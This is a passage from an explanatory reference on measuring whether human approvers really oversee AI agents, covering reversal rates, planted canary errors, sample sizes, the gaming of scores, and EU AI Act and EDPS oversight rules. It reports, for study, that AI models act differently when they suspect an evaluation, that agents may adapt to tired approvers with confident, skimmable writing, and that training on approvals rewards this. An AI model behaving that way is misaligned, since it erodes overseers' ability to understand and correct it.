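The planted errors are better evidence than the log, because even careful reviewers have little to edit or reject when the agent is very good. The definition of T2 sets no minimum review time or catch rate, so a bank and its regulator could disagree about the same log. The draft is right that a change to the model or its software that could alter the agent's behaviour should ordinarily void the profile and require the bank to test again.

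Besides monitoring review times and disagreement, Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also recommend auditing past decisions, which could supply the data for a reversal rate. More unusually, they propose checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. If it does, the agent may be adapting to a tired approver, and a measurement taken when approvers were rested would overstate how much tired approvers know.

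### Who decides what the right answer was?

To calculate a reversal rate, an investigator needs a reference answer for each approval, but reviewers with the same evidence will sometimes disagree. Suppose three reviewers independently check the 200 approvals and find seven that all three would withdraw and 16 that at least one would. The reversal rate is then between 3.5 and 8 percent, depending on how much agreement the investigator requires. Publishing the range is more honest than having the reviewers discuss the hard cases until they agree, because a single agreed rate would hide how debatable those cases were.

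Reviewers also make simple mistakes, and when harm is rare, their wrong withdrawals can outnumber the correct ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and approvers refuse 40.7 percent of the harmful ones, a sample of 1,000 approvals will contain, on average, fewer than one that was harmful. A reviewer who wrongly withdraws 1 percent of good approvals would add about ten mistaken withdrawals. A second reviewer should therefore check every withdrawal, mixed with some approvals that the first reviewer upheld, without being told which are which.

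The user is usually the best judge of what a lost file was worth, but other people may bear the loss. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that delegates authority to an agent from people affected by its actions, who may never have authorized anything. In the invoice example, the user might later decide that sending the raw rows was fine, while the suppliers whose prices are in those rows might disagree. An investigator who asked only the user would then count no harm. It would be better to report the reversal rate from the user's point of view and, for actions that affect other people, a second rate based on what those people had agreed to.

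Some effects, such as the loss of a client's goodwill, take months to appear, and nobody may ever connect them with the agent's action. The investigator can't wait indefinitely, so the practical course is to publish the losses known by a fixed date, such as 30 days after the action. Rechecking a small part of the sample a year later would show how much the first count missed. Zhu and Cai want affected people to be able to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. Complaints from these people would also reveal some of the delayed harm.

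### Rare disasters need large samples

If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen approvals and finds none that should be reversed, we can be 95 percent confident that the reversal rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that fewer than one approval in 1,000 is mistaken, a company would need about 3,000 reviews with no reversals. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 is mistaken, it would need about 30,000. At ten minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work.

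Sampling risky actions more heavily makes the task more manageable. Suppose a company has 10,000 approvals, of which 500 involve deletions, payments or messages to outsiders. It reviews 200 of these and would reverse 20, or 10 percent. It also reviews 300 of the 9,500 routine approvals and would reverse three, or 1 percent. The overall rate has to weight each group by its real size:

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

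Simply dividing the 23 reversals by the 500 reviews would give 4.6 percent, over three times too high.

The company shouldn't skip the routine group, even though most of those reviews will be dull. The group is so large that it contributes about two thirds of the overall rate in this example. A command like `make clean` may also look routine and still destroy the source code.

Seeded tests remove the need to wait for rare harm, but measuring the later steps still takes many planted requests. Of 100 planted requests in the earlier example, only 42 would reach the step where a person understood the harm and had to decide. With so few cases, the 90 percent refusal rate at that step would be uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction. Planted requests also can't show how often real disasters occur or how bad they are, so a company needs audits as well.

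Even a large audit may contain no catastrophe, and its average loss would then leave out the event that matters most. The investigator should publish the loss from missing context with its uncertainty, and show how it would change with one more severe case in the sample. In the audit of 210 requests, replacing one harmless approval with a third database deletion would raise the loss from 25.1 to 36.5 minutes.

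### Recognizable tests, surveillance and gaming

People look harder when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted flaws to overstate real-world detection. They note that AI models also behave differently when they suspect an evaluation. A company could estimate the effect by planting tests at different rates for randomly chosen groups of approvers, perhaps one request in 50 for one group and one in 500 for another. If the second group refuses a much smaller share of its tests, its rate is the better guide to ordinary work, and approvers who faced no tests would probably refuse an even smaller share of flawed requests.

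Mitchell and colleagues warn about workplace surveillance, and one risk is that an employer could reuse the data to judge people's performance. Audits with full evidence are especially intrusive, because the trace can contain private messages and files unrelated to the decision. Publishing results only for whole teams would remove some of the danger. This would sacrifice little accuracy, since the airport data suggest that a person's score is unreliable until they have faced about 100 planted threats. Missing one canary would mostly be bad luck, so it would be a poor reason to discipline someone.

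Any single score can be gamed. Refusing everything scores well on a test without safe twins, and a company can also score well by planting only obvious disasters. The remedy is to report pairs of measures in which improving one tends to worsen the other, such as unsafe approvals and false refusals, or effect coverage and the time people need to read the prompt.

Combining them into one weighted average would bring the problem back, because a company could make up for missed payments with fast reviews of harmless edits. The financial-services draft handles this with floors, minimum conditions an agent has to meet. A bank can't issue a profile for an agent that fails any safety floor, even if the agent's average performance is high. At the draft's highest level of assurance, an independent assessor runs the tests, which makes it harder for a bank to choose convenient ones.

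Training can lead the agent to game the measure. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next model on them. If tired people approve confident summaries without reading closely, training will favor confident summaries. The approval rate would rise while approvers knew less. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers can break the loop only by auditing approvals against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing the agent.

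### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to override the output, stop the system and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

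These duties concern what a system makes possible. The article doesn't require anyone to show that an overseer understood a particular decision, and it sets no minimum for comprehension, review time or error detection. The closest it comes to a numerical minimum is a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

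The chain formula shows how much a second person could help. In the earlier example, an approver who sees a displayed harm understands and refuses it 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of the time. If two people decide independently and either can refuse, the chance of an informed refusal rises from 37.8 to

0.6 × (1 − 0.37²) = 51.8 percent

Adding more approvers can't raise the figure above 60 percent if they all see the same prompt, because the prompt doesn't show the other 40 percent of harms.

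Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover most of the agents in this reference. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan among its high-risk uses. An agent that screens CVs would count as high-risk, but one that tidies a programmer's folder does none of these things.

A company can't escape the rules for high-risk AI systems by adding an approval prompt. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person takes part in its decisions, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The Commission has published the draft for comment before adopting a final version.

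In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk requirements. They will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

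The same law softens a duty that covers all AI systems, including coding agents. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Complying with either version would not have shown the user what `git clean -fdx` was about to delete, but the new one gives a regulator less reason to ask whether the training worked.

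A technical standard could still introduce a metric. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft European standard on human oversight, which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. According to European Parliament Research, a system that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. A test of overseers' understanding in such a standard would therefore matter considerably, even if the standard remained voluntary. By October, only a standard on quality management had been published. The Commission also planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements in 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

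The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more practical advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The report defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarizes the report as requiring that operators have all the information they need to understand and evaluate a decision. An approval prompt with a large display gap would not meet that requirement.

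In May 2026, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (automated decision-making) added that oversight should be proportionate to the risk, well documented and backed by training. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist also covers whether an organisation keeps logs and has key performance indicators for its oversight. Approval rates and response times would be poor choices for those indicators.
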